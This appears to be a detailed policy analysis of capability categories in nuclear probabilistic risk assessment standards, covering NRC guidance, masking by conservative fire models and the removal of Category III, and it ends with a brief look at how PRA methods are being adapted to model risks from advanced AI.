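Category II is most firmly established as the level peer reviewers use by default. When they write a finding about a part of a model that falls short, the finding carries over to later applications of the model. In 2020, NRC staff added guidance that before using a model for an application, a licensee should evaluate how findings from any peer review affect that application, make any necessary changes to the model, and document its reasons.

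NRC staff evaluations can go into considerable detail about how a licensee resolved findings. In one evaluation of an NFPA 805 application, staff attached separate tables for findings about internal events and findings about fires.

When an analysis meets Category II, reviewers don't write a finding because it falls short of Category III, even if the decision would benefit from the higher category. Someone has to notice that the application is unusually demanding and raise the point separately. Licensees are still formally required to decide which category each requirement needs, but in practice they rarely have to explain their choice unless the analysis falls below Category II.

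The same pattern may hold outside the United States. Jung, Jin and Kang (2024) note in *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* that Korea uses a similar framework. They cite the NRC's position on Categories I and II, but complain that Korean guidance does not explain in enough detail how to interpret peer review results for a particular use. They ask the regulator to supply that detail. Their complaint shows that the American standard is difficult to apply without guidance for each use, but it does not establish which category Korean plants aim for.

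### Why licensees settled on Category II

A plant normally has one base PRA, which supports every application its owner pursues, so the most demanding application sets the level for the parts of the model that applications share. For example, EPRI's pipe inspection guide accepts Category I for most of the requirements that have categories. But an owner who also wants flexible completion times has to meet Category II or explain each shortfall, so the lower level saves little work for pipe inspection.

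If this is the main reason, plants that use their models only for pipe inspection should have kept more Category I elements than plants with flexible completion times. Comparing the two groups' peer reviews would test that.

Licensees also had a clear reason to follow the standard route. In its surveillance notice, the NRC offered a model application and a model evaluation so that it could process requests efficiently. A licensee could still propose something different, but the staff warned that significant departures would require additional review, which might take more time and resources or end in rejection. This warning applied to any significant departure, not only to the use of a lower category.

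Some of these costs recur. Suppose a model falls short of Category II on ten requirements, and the licensee wants to change 40 test intervals over several years. If every shortfall could affect every change, the licensee would have to consider 400 combinations. It could dismiss many of them quickly and cover others with a single study. Bringing the model up to Category II on all ten requirements might still be cheaper, and the licensee would have to do it only once.

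A licensee that wanted to choose its own category for each requirement would also face a great deal of paperwork. EPRI assessed 307 requirements for internal events and floods, and Jung and colleagues count 169 for fires in the previous edition of the standard. Together that is 476 requirements to consider, not including those for earthquakes or high winds.

Dollar figures are scarce. Fleming's rough estimate of $1.5 million per plant predates these programs. In a 2020 briefing, Gilbertson and colleagues reported the staff's view that formally closing peer review findings reduces work for both licensees and the NRC. The staff also agreed that licensees should weigh the costs and benefits of closing a finding. The briefing gave no dollar amounts, so it supports the argument without showing how much money was at stake.

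Guidance that specifies a level below Category II is also rare. The clearest example for existing plants is the guidance on pipe inspection. This shortage is a cause of the convergence on Category II and partly a result of it. Once most owners have raised their models to Category II for other reasons, few will pay for a study showing where Category I would have been enough.

The shared model seems the strongest of these explanations, because it would push licensees toward Category II even if exceptions took little work to justify and every program had its own list of categories. The work of justifying exceptions then explains why licensees would upgrade minor elements too, instead of defending them one at a time.

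### Where lower rigor remained acceptable

The NRC accepted Category I for pipe inspection on a large scale and used it as the level for new reactor designs, so Category II did not become a minimum for every use of a PRA. But both cases are unusual. Pipe inspection relies on the PRA model less than the other four programs do, and an unbuilt plant has no operating records to provide plant-specific data.

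The surveillance program also lets a licensee with no adequate model for a hazard such as earthquakes use a bounding analysis instead, which looks more lenient than Category I. To compensate, the NRC requires the bounding analysis to show an increase at least ten times smaller than the usual guideline, so less than 10⁻⁷ per year for CDF and 10⁻⁸ per year for LERF. A licensee can skip the bounding analysis if it can show by qualitative arguments that the effect is negligible or zero.

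So a licensee with a simple earthquake model might have to account for every Category II requirement the model doesn't meet, while a licensee with no earthquake model could address earthquake risk by argument alone. The difference is partly justified, because the second licensee is allowed only a tenth as much added risk. Still, the expectation of Category II applies only to the models a licensee uses, not to everything that could damage the plant.

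The NRC was more cautious about completion times. In the 2018 draft, Cusumano noted that the staff would expect additional license requirements if an incomplete PRA relied on bounding analysis.

### The case for a common default

Choosing categories to suit a specific change works for a single request, such as a longer repair time for a diesel generator. It works poorly for the surveillance and completion time programs, where the NRC approves a procedure and the licensee makes the later decisions itself. NRC staff wrote in the earlier template that the licensee is implementing a process for determining completion times rather than requesting particular changes to them.

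Nobody can list all the decisions in advance. In the completion time program, a pump might break while a diesel is already out for maintenance, and the licensee then has at most 12 hours to recalculate. The licensee has no time to decide whether a Category I treatment of the pump is good enough for this combination. A common level across the model is reasonable because almost any part could matter.

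A default also helps make reviews fairer and faster. Two licensees that ask for the same flexibility know what the NRC will compare their models with, and the staff can concentrate on the exceptions.

The objection to Category II as the default is that owners may spend money on analysis they don't need for any decision. Category II limits this waste by concentrating on the significant contributors, but an owner interested only in pipe inspection would still gain little from Category II estimates of every significant operator error. EPRI's list of lower categories is useful for such an owner.

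A default can also become a maximum, as Fleming had feared. The templates for surveillance frequencies and completion times refer throughout to Category II and don't provide for an easier review if a licensee reaches Category III. A licensee would therefore have needed some other reason to pay for Category III, such as a better understanding of its own plant. The templates don't show how often licensees aimed for it.

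## What happens when one model mixes categories

Even licensees that aim for Category II throughout usually end up with models that mix categories. According to ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2015), a companion standard that largely repeats the 2009 edition's general sections, a model will normally have parts in all three categories and may have some that fall short of Category I. The two societies asked only that the model be "coherent", so that each part supplies what the next one needs. For example, analysts sort core damage accidents into groups, and those groups have to match the event trees that model how the accidents progress in the containment.

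### Why models come out uneven

Reviewers grade each requirement separately, so nothing in the scheme pushes a model toward one level. Publishing the standards in different years also contributed to the mixing. ASME published requirements for internal events in 2002, and the American Nuclear Society followed with standards for external hazards in 2003 and internal fires in 2007.

Analysts also save effort on purpose. In a fire model, they start with rough, high estimates for many rooms and study only the rooms that look important. The NRC accepts this, as long as analysts address every technical characteristic to some degree. The rough estimates for the remaining rooms stay in the plant's total, so a fire CDF normally includes some deliberately high numbers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Fire Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes the realism of a fire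 model as often a trade-off between modeling effort and the plant's needs.

The parts of a model also depend on one another. Analysts usually build the fire, earthquake and high wind models by modifying the internal-events model. A crude treatment of a cooling system in the internal-events model can therefore carry over to all the others, even if reviewers rated the rest of the fire or earthquake work highly.

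### When a crude part does no harm

Sometimes a missing or simplified part of a risk model cannot affect the decision. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a licensee that wants to change a rule that applies only while the reactor is running. The change does not affect the risk during shutdown, so the lack of a shutdown model does not matter.

The NRC lets analysts skip detailed modeling of a hazard that could matter in principle if a demonstrably conservative analysis puts the core damage frequency (CDF) from that hazard below 10⁻⁶ per year. They can also skip it if the event the plant was designed to withstand has a frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year and would lead to core damage less than one time in ten, which also puts the CDF below 10⁻⁶. A new design whose total CDF is below 10⁻⁶ needs a lower cutoff.

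The agency's documents conflict on another criterion. Regulatory Guide 1.200 lets analysts drop a hazard if the plant meets the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review license applications. Drouin and colleagues reject that justification for hazards missing from a model, because a calculation might still give a CDF too high to ignore.

A crude part of the model can also be harmless when it is large. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year from internal events. A realistic fire model would add 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the owner has only a bounding model, which adds 6 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The owner wants to make a change that affects only internal events and adds 5 × 10⁻⁶. For an increase of that size, the total has to be below 10⁻⁴ under Regulatory Guide 1.174. It is below that with either fire model, so the owner has no reason to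 pay for a better one.

### How a high estimate can hide a component

Suppose the same owner wants to rank equipment by importance. One component fails 5 times in 1,000 demands. The sequences in which it fails have a combined frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, all from internal events.

| | Internal events alone | With the realistic fire model | With the bounding fire model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
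| CDF per year | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Component's share of CDF (Fussell-Vesely importance) | 2% | 0.67% | 0.29% | 0.5% |
| Risk achievement worth | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2 |

The component passes both tests for significance with the realistic fire model and fails both with the bounding model, although nothing about the component or the accidents it contributes to has changed. PRA specialists call this masking. It can happen even when the fire estimate is less than three times too high. The component's share drops below 0.5% once the fire CDF passes 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is one and a half times the realistic value.

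If the owner relied on the combined ranking alone, it could put the component in the low-importance group and apply lighter rules to it. Those rules could be too light because of a pessimistic estimate of fire risk, even though the component has nothing to do with fires.

### How a high baseline can hide an increase

Conservative modeling can also hide the effect of a plant change. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a fire leaves the steam-driven pump as the only way to cool the core. The pump fails 5 times in 100, so the frequency of core damage from such fires is 10⁻⁴ × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

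Tracing the pump's cables through the plant takes time. Drouin and colleagues explain that, to limit this work, fire analysts do not always credit every system that could help. If they assume that the fire disables the pump, the frequency becomes 10⁻⁴ per year.

The licensee then takes the pump out of service for repair. In the realistic model, the frequency rises by 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. In the simplified model it does not rise, because the analysts had already assumed the pump would not work. Under the completion time program, the realistic increase alone would call for precautions if the repair took longer than about four days. The licensee with the simplified model would see no added fire risk however long the repair took. Saunders and Burns, two industry consultants, warned in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models* (2014) that conservative fire models could mask such increases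 in completion time evaluations.

Whether an assumption is conservative also depends on the question. ASME/ANS give the example of hydrogen, which forms when hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. An analyst might assume that all the cladding reacts, which sounds as pessimistic as possible, and that the hydrogen spreads evenly through a large containment building. The mixture might then be too thin to burn, so the calculated pressure would hardly rise. A more detailed analysis might show hydrogen collecting in small areas, where an explosion could threaten the building.

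In a Level 2 model, each core damage accident ends in one of several kinds of release. If analysts overstate the frequency of one kind, they understate another. They may therefore be unable to simplify part of the model "on the safe side" when a decision depends on several kinds of release.

### Adding results across hazards

Drouin and colleagues consider it mathematically correct to add the core damage frequencies from different hazards, because the hazards are independent. The same applies to large early release frequencies and to changes in either measure. But they tell users to consider known conservatism before comparing the sum with a guideline, especially if the conservatism hides the real contributors to risk or pushes the total over the guideline. In the second case, a more detailed analysis may lower the total.

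Importance measures need more care. Fussell-Vesely importance is a share, so an analyst who simply adds a component's importance for internal events to its importance for fires gets a meaningless number. The correct method is to weight each share by the CDF of its hazard. For the component in the table, that gives:

(2% × 10⁻⁵ + 0% × 2 × 10⁻⁵) / (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.67%

An inflated fire CDF causes masking by giving too much weight to the zero. Drouin and colleagues therefore doubt that merging the models would produce good combined importance measures when the hazards are modeled with different levels of conservatism. They recommend giving decision-makers the results for each contributor along with the total.

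In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC asks analysts to examine the sources of uncertainty in each hazard group separately before they combine the results. It also asks for sensitivity studies that vary key assumptions one at a time and in logical combinations.

This matters a great deal for equipment categorization under 10 CFR 50.69, where licensees may use the base PRA as it stands. Under the industry's guideline, licensees rank components within each hazard they have modeled and also by a weighted combination of the hazards. The component in the example accounts for 2% of the CDF from internal events, so the ranking within internal events would identify it even though the combined ranking would not.

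The ranking for a single hazard and the combined ranking each correct for a weakness in the other. A component can rank as significant for a minor hazard such as high winds, and the combined ranking shows how little that matters to the plant as a whole.

Ranking by hazard does not help with the pump whose cables nobody traced. If analysts assume the fire always disables the pump, its random failures add nothing to the fire CDF, so the pump gets no importance in the fire ranking. Ranking by hazard also does not prevent masking within a single hazard, where one crude fire scenario can hide another.

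### How much do fire models overstate risk?

Most of the evidence on uneven conservatism concerns fires. *Fire PRA Maturity and Realism*, an NRC staff paper by Siu, Coyne and colleagues, averages the figures for 20 reactors whose owners applied to use NFPA 805 between 2008 and 2013. The average fire CDF was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and fires accounted for about 70% of the total CDF on average. In studies from the 1990s, fires were important at many plants but did not dominate the risk to this extent. The newer models might be too pessimistic, but the older ones might also have underestimated fire risk.

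Saunders and Burns argued that the newer models were too pessimistic. They took the fire models of three unnamed operating plants and replaced one assumption at a time with a less conservative one. The table shows how much the fire CDF fell for five of the ten changes.

| Less conservative assumption | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical cabinet fires are too small to damage the cables at risk | 69% | 72% | 34% |
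| The fire brigade and operators stop fires from growing to fill a room | 64% | 1% | 4% |
| Operators do no worse than in accidents without a fire | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Damaged circuits are less likely to make equipment operate by itself, and do so for less time | 41% | 22% | 30% |
| The fire causes a reactor shutdown only if analysts know that it would | 21% | 4% | 13% |

Together, the ten changes cut the fire CDF by up to about a factor of ten and changed the ranking of fires. At one plant, a single fire scenario accounted for about 5% of the original fire CDF and about 40% of the reduced one. If that plant's total fell tenfold, the scenario's own frequency hardly changed, from 5% to 4% of the original total, and its original share was small because the estimates for other fires were larger and more doubtful. Low-voltage panels and motor control centers, which supply power to pumps and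 valves, also became more prominent at one plant.

These results show convincingly that conservatism can distort a ranking. They are weaker evidence that the true fire risk is ten times lower, because several of the changes assume the best case. For example, real cabinet fires sometimes damage cables, and an unknown effect on the plant may not be zero.

The NRC staff disputed another of the ten changes, which lowered the frequency of fires and so reduced the CDF by 21% to 25%. According to Siu and colleagues, the concern that models overestimate how often fires start was based on a supposed decline in fires that later evidence disproved.

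### What actual fires suggest

No fire has damaged a reactor core at a US plant, so Siu and colleagues compared the models with close calls. Analysts had estimated the chance that each serious fire would have led to core damage. Following an earlier analysis by R. H. V. Gallucci, Siu and colleagues counted each fire as that fraction of an accident.

The answer depended almost entirely on one event, the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The analysis counted it as 0.2 of an accident, though other estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.4. The other fires in the analysis added up to about 0.001. With Browns Ferry included, the average CDF from experience was somewhat higher than the average from the licensees' models, but it was much lower without that fire.

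Plants made many improvements after Browns Ferry, so Siu and colleagues judged that the result that excluded it was probably closer to the truth. But they were uneasy about discarding the most serious event on the grounds that plants had fixed the problem. They found only "mild support" for the view that fire models were conservative, and could not say by how much.

Siu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rates of less serious outcomes, for which there is more data. Three recent NRC plant models, built with information from licensees' NFPA 805 applications, predicted between 0.06 and 0.30 fire-related reactor shutdowns per reactor per year. The actual rate from 1980 to 2012 was about 0.03. The models also predicted that fires would cut off a plant's grid connection about 0.008 to 0.015 times per year, compared with an actual rate of about 0.002. Fires in the plant yard ranked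 first or second in all three models, although none of the 50 such fires that Siu and colleagues found in reports from 1985 to 2012 came close to causing core damage.

These comparisons are better evidence of conservatism than the count of close calls, but they concern the early stages of an accident. Analysts refine a fire model mainly where it affects the estimated core damage frequency (CDF), so they may overstate how often fires shut the reactor down and still get a reasonable CDF.

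Fire models also did not address some kinds of events that have happened at nuclear plants. The 2010 event at the Robinson plant in South Carolina involved two fires, and the second resulted from the first event. At Rancho Seco in California in 1984, debris from a hydrogen explosion seems to have done most of the damage. Siu and colleagues could not estimate how much such omissions mattered.

Fire models probably overstated the risk, although nobody has established a reliable correction factor. The hypothetical component is masked even when the fire estimate is only 1.5 times too high, so an owner can take masking seriously without accepting the industry's factor of ten.

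### Remedies

A bounding analysis is the remedy that takes the least effort, and it works well when the only question is whether a total stays under a limit. Drouin and colleagues describe a progression from a bounding analysis to a conservative one and then to a limited but realistic one, and analysts can stop as soon as the answer is clear. But when analysts rank equipment, a bounding estimate in the total causes the masking.

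A licensee can also narrow the application. For example, if it has no model of shutdown accidents, it can exclude the equipment that operators would need in them. This requires no extra analysis but gives up some of the benefit.

Well-chosen sensitivity studies can reveal masking. The owner in the example has only the bounding model, so it does not know that the realistic fire CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁵. It can still set the fire CDF to zero and rank the components on internal events alone.

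The analyst has to assume that the steam-driven pump survives the fire and then recalculate the effect of taking it out of service. This optimistic assumption reverses the usual practice, but it is needed for a cautious estimate of the increase in risk.

Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead, which is a good reason for the NRC to ask for combinations. If the ten reductions that Saunders and Burns found at Plant 1 were independent, together they would cut the fire CDF by a factor of about 160. The largest combined reduction at any of the three plants was a factor of about ten. Some of the changes evidently remove the same risk. For example, a fire too small to damage cables cannot cause faulty signals in them either.

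EPRI published a framework in 2008 for choosing and interpreting such studies. It covers only internal events at full power and assumes a base model that largely meets Category II. Analysts can use the approach for other hazards, but EPRI developed it for the part of the model where rigor usually varies least.

Reporting each hazard separately takes little effort, and licensees should do it in any case. A decision-maker who sees that a bounding fire model contributes 6 × 10⁻⁵ of a total of 7 × 10⁻⁵ will know to distrust the combined ranking, but someone still has to judge how far off the fire figure might be.

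Only refinement removes the cause, but it can be expensive because a fire model typically has hundreds or thousands of scenarios, and each may leave operators with different instruments and different amounts of time. Siu and colleagues thought that a model detailed enough for every possible application would cost too much. They also questioned whether some improvements the industry wanted would change the results enough to justify the work.

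A sensible order is to report the hazards separately, then run the sensitivity studies, then refine only the parts of the model that change a decision. In the example, the owner could keep its bounding fire model and classify the component by its importance for internal events. It would need to trace the pump's cables only if it wanted to rely on the fire model when taking the pump out of service.

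### Would one grade for the whole model work better?

A single grade would be easier for outsiders to understand and could discourage owners from neglecting one hazard, but it would be hard to set. If it equaled the grade of the weakest part, the invented plant would get a low grade because of its fire model. That would be a fair warning for someone ranking equipment, but it would wrongly count against the plant change for which the bounding model was good enough. If the grade were an average, excellent work on internal events could make up for a fire model that distorts the ranking.

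A stronger proposal would require at least Category II for every part. The owner would then need more realistic estimates for the significant fires, which would probably bring the fire CDF closer to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and reveal the component. This may well be worth the cost for a licensee that plans to use its model for many decisions.

Models of different hazards can meet the same category and still differ in how realistic they are. The NRC generally expected Category II for the fire models that licensees built for NFPA 805, yet the dispute over realism was largely about those models. Analysts could do everything Category II required and still overstate fire risk, because the accepted data on how fires start and spread were conservative. To tell whether one hazard is masking another, a reader needs an estimate of how far each result may be off and in which direction. A capability category does not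 provide that estimate, whether it applies to one requirement or to the whole model.

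## Why Category III was removed, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, NRC staff dropped Category III from the general guidance in Regulatory Guide 1.200. ASME and ANS removed it from the standard in May 2022. But for existing plants, the NRC still appears to endorse the 2009 edition, which has all three categories.

### What changed in the NRC's guide

Revisions 2 and 3 of the guide both explain how much the rigor can vary from one requirement to the next, and they differ mainly at the upper end of that range.

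| | Revision 2 (March 2009) | Revision 3 (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of rigor | From the minimum, through current good practice, to the state of the art | From the minimum to current good practice |
| Most applications | Category II is adequate | Category II is acceptable |
| Less demanding applications | Category I may be enough for some requirements | The same |
| More demanding applications | Category III may be necessary for specific requirements | Good practice may not be acceptable |
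| Edition endorsed | 2009 | 2009, with alternative earthquake requirements from 2017 |

NRC staff did not include Category III in their list of main changes at the front of Revision 3. They may have been anticipating the next edition of the standard, which the societies were already drafting.

The staff used pipe failures to show that good practice is not always enough. Analysts do not normally include them in a base PRA, but a licensee needs them in the model if it wants to change how it inspects, repairs or replaces pipes.

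Category III met a different need. It mostly required more care with things already in the model, such as failure rates and operator errors, so a licensee could have taken that care throughout and still had no pipe failures in the model. For most other requirements, pipe inspection needs less than Category II, as EPRI and the NRC had agreed. One application can therefore need less than good practice in most of the model and more in one place. The IAEA's special attributes, which add particular features to a sound base model, suit this situation better than a higher category.

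The new wording is therefore more accurate, but it tells licensees less about what to do. Under Revision 2, a licensee with a demanding application could look up the Category III text for the relevant requirement. Revision 3 warns that good practice may not be enough and leaves the remedy to the guidance for each application.

### The committee's reasons

A joint committee of the two societies maintains the standard. The American National Standards Institute approved the new edition on May 11, 2022, and the societies published it on May 31. *The Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment standard for nuclear power plant applications* (Schroeder, 2022) reports that most of the edition's 400 pages had been stable for a year by publication. The committee had therefore probably settled on two categories by mid-2021.

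ASME gives the committee's reasons in the foreword to the 2024 edition. Category II already calls for refined, realistic analysis of whatever contributes significantly to risk. Doing more is "not discouraged", but the committee saw no need to write it into a standard meant to set minimum requirements for an adequate analysis.

The argument about minimum requirements is incomplete, because the standard still has two levels. The original drafters meant Category III to be the minimum for decisions that depend heavily on the absolute numbers, and licensees still need such a minimum if they still face those decisions. The committee's case therefore depends on whether anyone needed Category III in practice.

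The foreword gives no figures on this, but the limited evidence suggests that regulators rarely asked for Category III. None of the five main licensing programs set it as the expected level, not even the one for completion times, and EPRI did not assign Category III alone to any requirement for pipe inspection.

That is good evidence of low demand from the NRC, but it doesn't show how often analysts reached Category III anyway. A count across peer review reports would show how often they did.

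The foreword mentions no objections either. Several people who had argued over Draft 12 in 2000 were still involved when the committee removed Category III from a companion standard in 2024. The roster in ASME/ANS lists Karl Fleming, George Apostolakis, Robert Budnitz and Ray Schneider as members and Sidney Bernsen as a contributing member, but it does not show how anyone voted.

### More than a deleted column

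The committee also rewrote many of the requirements that remained. Jung and colleagues compared the fire requirements in the old and new editions. They call the removal of Category III the most important change in the whole standard, and their comparison shows that the new Category II sometimes differs from the old one.

For example, the 2022 edition replaces the separate Category II and III limits for dropping fire compartments that contribute little to risk with a single set of screening criteria. Each dropped compartment must contribute less than 1%, or less than 10⁻⁸ per year to the CDF and 10⁻⁹ per year to the LERF. Either way, the dropped compartments together can contribute no more than 5%.

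Suppose a plant has 40 minor compartments that each contribute 0.2% of the fire CDF. If only the limits on the total applied, and each limit were measured against the fire CDF, the analyst could drop the following numbers of compartments.

| | Limit on the total | Compartments the analyst can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Category II, 2009 edition | Less than 10% | All 40 |
| Category III, 2009 edition | Less than 1% | 4 |
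| 2022 edition | No more than 5% | 25 |

Here the committee set a limit between the two old ones, so part of Category III survived as a stricter minimum.

Elsewhere, the revision made the text more general. Nine requirements for selecting and locating electrical cables became one, which calls for "a structured and systematic process". The number of fire requirements fell from 169 to 139, although the total for the whole standard rose significantly. Jung and colleagues think the shorter text will make the standard more efficient to use. But peer reviewers, who used to have a more detailed list to check, now have to decide for themselves whether a process is systematic enough.

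### What was lost

The main practical loss is the requirement for plant-specific data on equipment that looks unimportant in the base PRA but becomes important when other equipment is out of service. Category III called for such data, where available, on all equipment, so analysts did not have to know in advance which items would matter.

In the earlier example, a Category II model can leave out the two pumps' poor record because the pumps look insignificant with the generic failure rate. The loss of both pumps accounts for 0.08% of the plant's CDF, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year if the CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

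Now the licensee takes one pump out for repair under the completion time program. Only the other pump has to fail, so the frequency is a thousand times higher. The program calls for precautions if the licensee expects the repair to add more than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. Leaving out shared causes and the LERF, the results are:

| | With the generic value | With the plant's record |
|---|---|---|
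| Failure probability of the remaining pump | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| Core damage frequency from this cause, per year | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Repair time that calls for precautions | More than 23 days | More than 8 days |

A licensee planning a two-week repair would take no precautions if it used the generic value, although the plant's own record calls for them.

The committee's stated reason does not cover this case, because Category II requires realism only for what is significant in the base PRA. A careful licensee could catch the problem by applying the NRC's broader test of significance for applications, but only if it thought to check this pump among the many possible combinations of equipment.

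The example is modest, though, since the precautions come late but the repair stays well within the program's main limit. Collecting plant data on every component also costs money, and most of the data would never affect a decision. A sensible middle course would be to require plant data for all equipment that a licensee can take out of service under the program, whatever its significance in the base PRA.

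The industry also lost a target above Category II. Fleming had worried in 2000 that with a single level, everyone would reach it and stop. Under the 2022 edition, peer reviewers cannot record that an analysis goes beyond Category II, so a utility that pays for better work gets no higher grade.

A written description of the state of the art soon goes out of date. The societies revised the standard in 2013 and then not again until 2022, apart from an alternative set of earthquake requirements. Category III, the column for the state of the art, also never fitted well with the NRC's principle that a PRA standard should rest on current good practices that appear in public documents. That principle is the same in Revisions 2 and 3.

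However, this objection applies to only part of Category III. Much of the category required analysts to apply ordinary methods to every item instead of just the significant ones. For example, the calculation for the pump is a routine Bayesian update, and a requirement to do it for every component would not have become outdated.

In the 2022 edition, the committee moved most of the notes and commentary into appendices that are for information only. It could have moved the Category III text there too, which would have kept a public description of better practice without making it a requirement.

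### Requirements for new methods

The 2022 edition also added a section on newly developed methods. This section addressed a gap that NRC staff had found in their fire protection reviews and had already covered in Revision 3 of their guide.

Suppose a consultant invents a new way to estimate how often a fire in an electrical cabinet damages nearby cables. Under Revision 3, reviewers first examine the method apart from any plant. If the method passes, a licensee can build it into its plant's model. That counts as an upgrade, so a second peer review has to check whether the plant's analysts applied the method correctly before the licensee uses the upgraded model, even in a program that the NRC has already approved.

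The rule on findings is stricter for new methods than for the base PRA. A licensee cannot use a new method in a model that supports licensing applications if the reviewers judged the method unacceptable or if any of their findings on it remains open. If the method's supporters cannot close a finding through an endorsed review process, they can submit the method to the NRC. By contrast, a licensee can use its base PRA while ordinary findings are still open, if it deals with their effects.

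The new section provides criteria for judging unfamiliar methods. The 2009 edition called for more realism under Category III but had no such criteria, so an analyst who went beyond established practice could not easily prove that the result was an improvement. The new section may also encourage better methods, because one successful review can serve many plants.

But the section on new methods does not replace the rest of Category III. It would not prompt an analyst to update the pump's failure rate, because Bayesian updating is not new. It applies only after someone has chosen to develop a method, so a utility that uses only established methods can ignore it. It also sets no goal for how realistic a model should be.

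### The same design in other standards

The societies publish a separate standard for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, such as molten salt and high-temperature gas-cooled designs. They issued it in February 2021, before the new edition for existing plants. According to the NRC, the drafters worked on both documents at the same time and took much of the separate standard's content and structure from drafts of the new edition. The two-category design was therefore probably published first in the separate standard.

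This standard has a much wider scope than the one for existing plants. It covers all sources of radioactive material, all operating states and every step from the initiating event to the consequences for the public, except internal fires during low-power and shutdown operation. It also covers plants from design through operation. Many of these plants have not been built yet, so a requirement for extensive plant-specific data would have had little use at first.

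The Level 2 standard followed in June 2024. The societies had issued a trial version with three categories and collected comments on it for two years. They removed Category III from the final version, giving the same reason as before in nearly identical words.

The societies also redefined some of the entries under Category I, the lowest category, to make clear what each category requires. In the trial version, these entries read "No Requirement" for some supporting requirements, and a reviewer could reasonably wonder whether an analyst who had done nothing had met Category I or had not been assessed.

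That change matters more now that Category I is the only alternative to Category II, because a licensee that wants to justify a simpler analysis needs to know exactly what Category I requires.

The Level 2 standard also shows the difference between rigor and scope that the NRC raised with its pipe example. ANS News' *ANS issues standard for nuclear power plant applications* (2024) explains that the standard covers only accidents at a single reactor. It excludes combined releases from several reactors, such as those at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. An analyst could do excellent work on every requirement and still miss such an accident, and restoring Category III would not help. The societies are writing a separate standard for sites with several reactors.

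The 2024 edition of the main standard, issued that March, kept the two categories and made few changes. ANS News' *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard for level 1/large early release* (2024) reports that the committee expanded only two requirements, both on human reliability analysis, including HR-G3, which covers the factors behind operator errors. The societies can therefore still ask for better work by expanding individual requirements, without a third category.

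### What the NRC endorses

The table shows the position as of December 2026, as far as the NRC's published pages establish it.

| Standard | Issued | NRC position |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants, 2009 edition | February 2009 | Endorsed with exceptions and clarifications |
| Existing plants, 2022 edition | May 2022 | Endorsement planned |
| Existing plants, 2024 edition | March 2024 | No endorsement announced |
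| Non-light-water reactors | February 2021 | Endorsed with exceptions, for trial use |
| Level 2 | June 2024 | Endorsement planned |

The evidence for existing plants is slightly dated. In March 2025, the NRC said it expected to endorse the 2022 edition in the next technical revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, along with several other standards, including the one for Level 2, once they were available. In August 2025, Revision 3 of the guide was still the newest version in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

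A proposed Revision 4, NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), had a different purpose. It would have adapted the guide to a planned rule that extends PRA requirements to companies seeking separate permits to build and operate a reactor. NRC staff released the draft for a meeting with a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, three months before the societies published the new edition. The staff marked it as unreviewed and not an official agency position.

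The delay in endorsing the 2022 edition is long compared with the 2009 edition, which the NRC endorsed a month after it came out. The NRC then passed over the 2013 revision, and seven years later Revision 3 of the guide still endorsed the 2009 edition. In May 2024, Jung and colleagues wrote that they expected the NRC to endorse the 2022 edition soon.

Until it does, peer reviews for licensing at existing plants will still use a standard with three categories. A licensee whose reviewers use the 2022 edition has to show how that edition's criteria are consistent with those of the endorsed one. This should be easy for the fire compartments, because the new limit on the total is stricter than the old Category II limit. It may be harder where the committee condensed several detailed requirements into a general one.

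In March 2022, the NRC used a separate guide, Regulatory Guide 1.247, to endorse the 2021 standard for non-light-water reactors. *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) explains that NRC staff wanted experience with the guide before making it final. The staff received public comments that spring and made no changes in response. The trial period ended in May 2024 without a final version.

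On August 20, 2026, the agency reissued the guide for another trial, with minimal changes. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) says the staff can best settle the remaining technical issues by testing the guide on actual applications, which is much the same reason they gave for the first trial version of Regulatory Guide 1.200 in 2004. The public could comment until October 19, 2026, followed by a three-year trial that the NRC may extend. The staff then plan to issue a draft for another round of comments, so they are unlikely to have a final position on the standard before 2030.

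## What a graded standard for AI risk models could copy or avoid

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers published methods for modeling the risks of advanced AI, and a European code of practice began calling for developers to do such modeling. Developers also call their AI products models, so here "risk model" means the analysis and "AI system" means the product being analyzed.

### Scales that measure danger

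*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns PRA into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors trace the paths by which an AI system's abilities could harm society. They put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would need historical data that nobody has.

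In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to express risk in numbers. For deliberate misuse, their models multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. Analysts estimate each quantity without AI, then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI systems then available raised the estimated risk in seven. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

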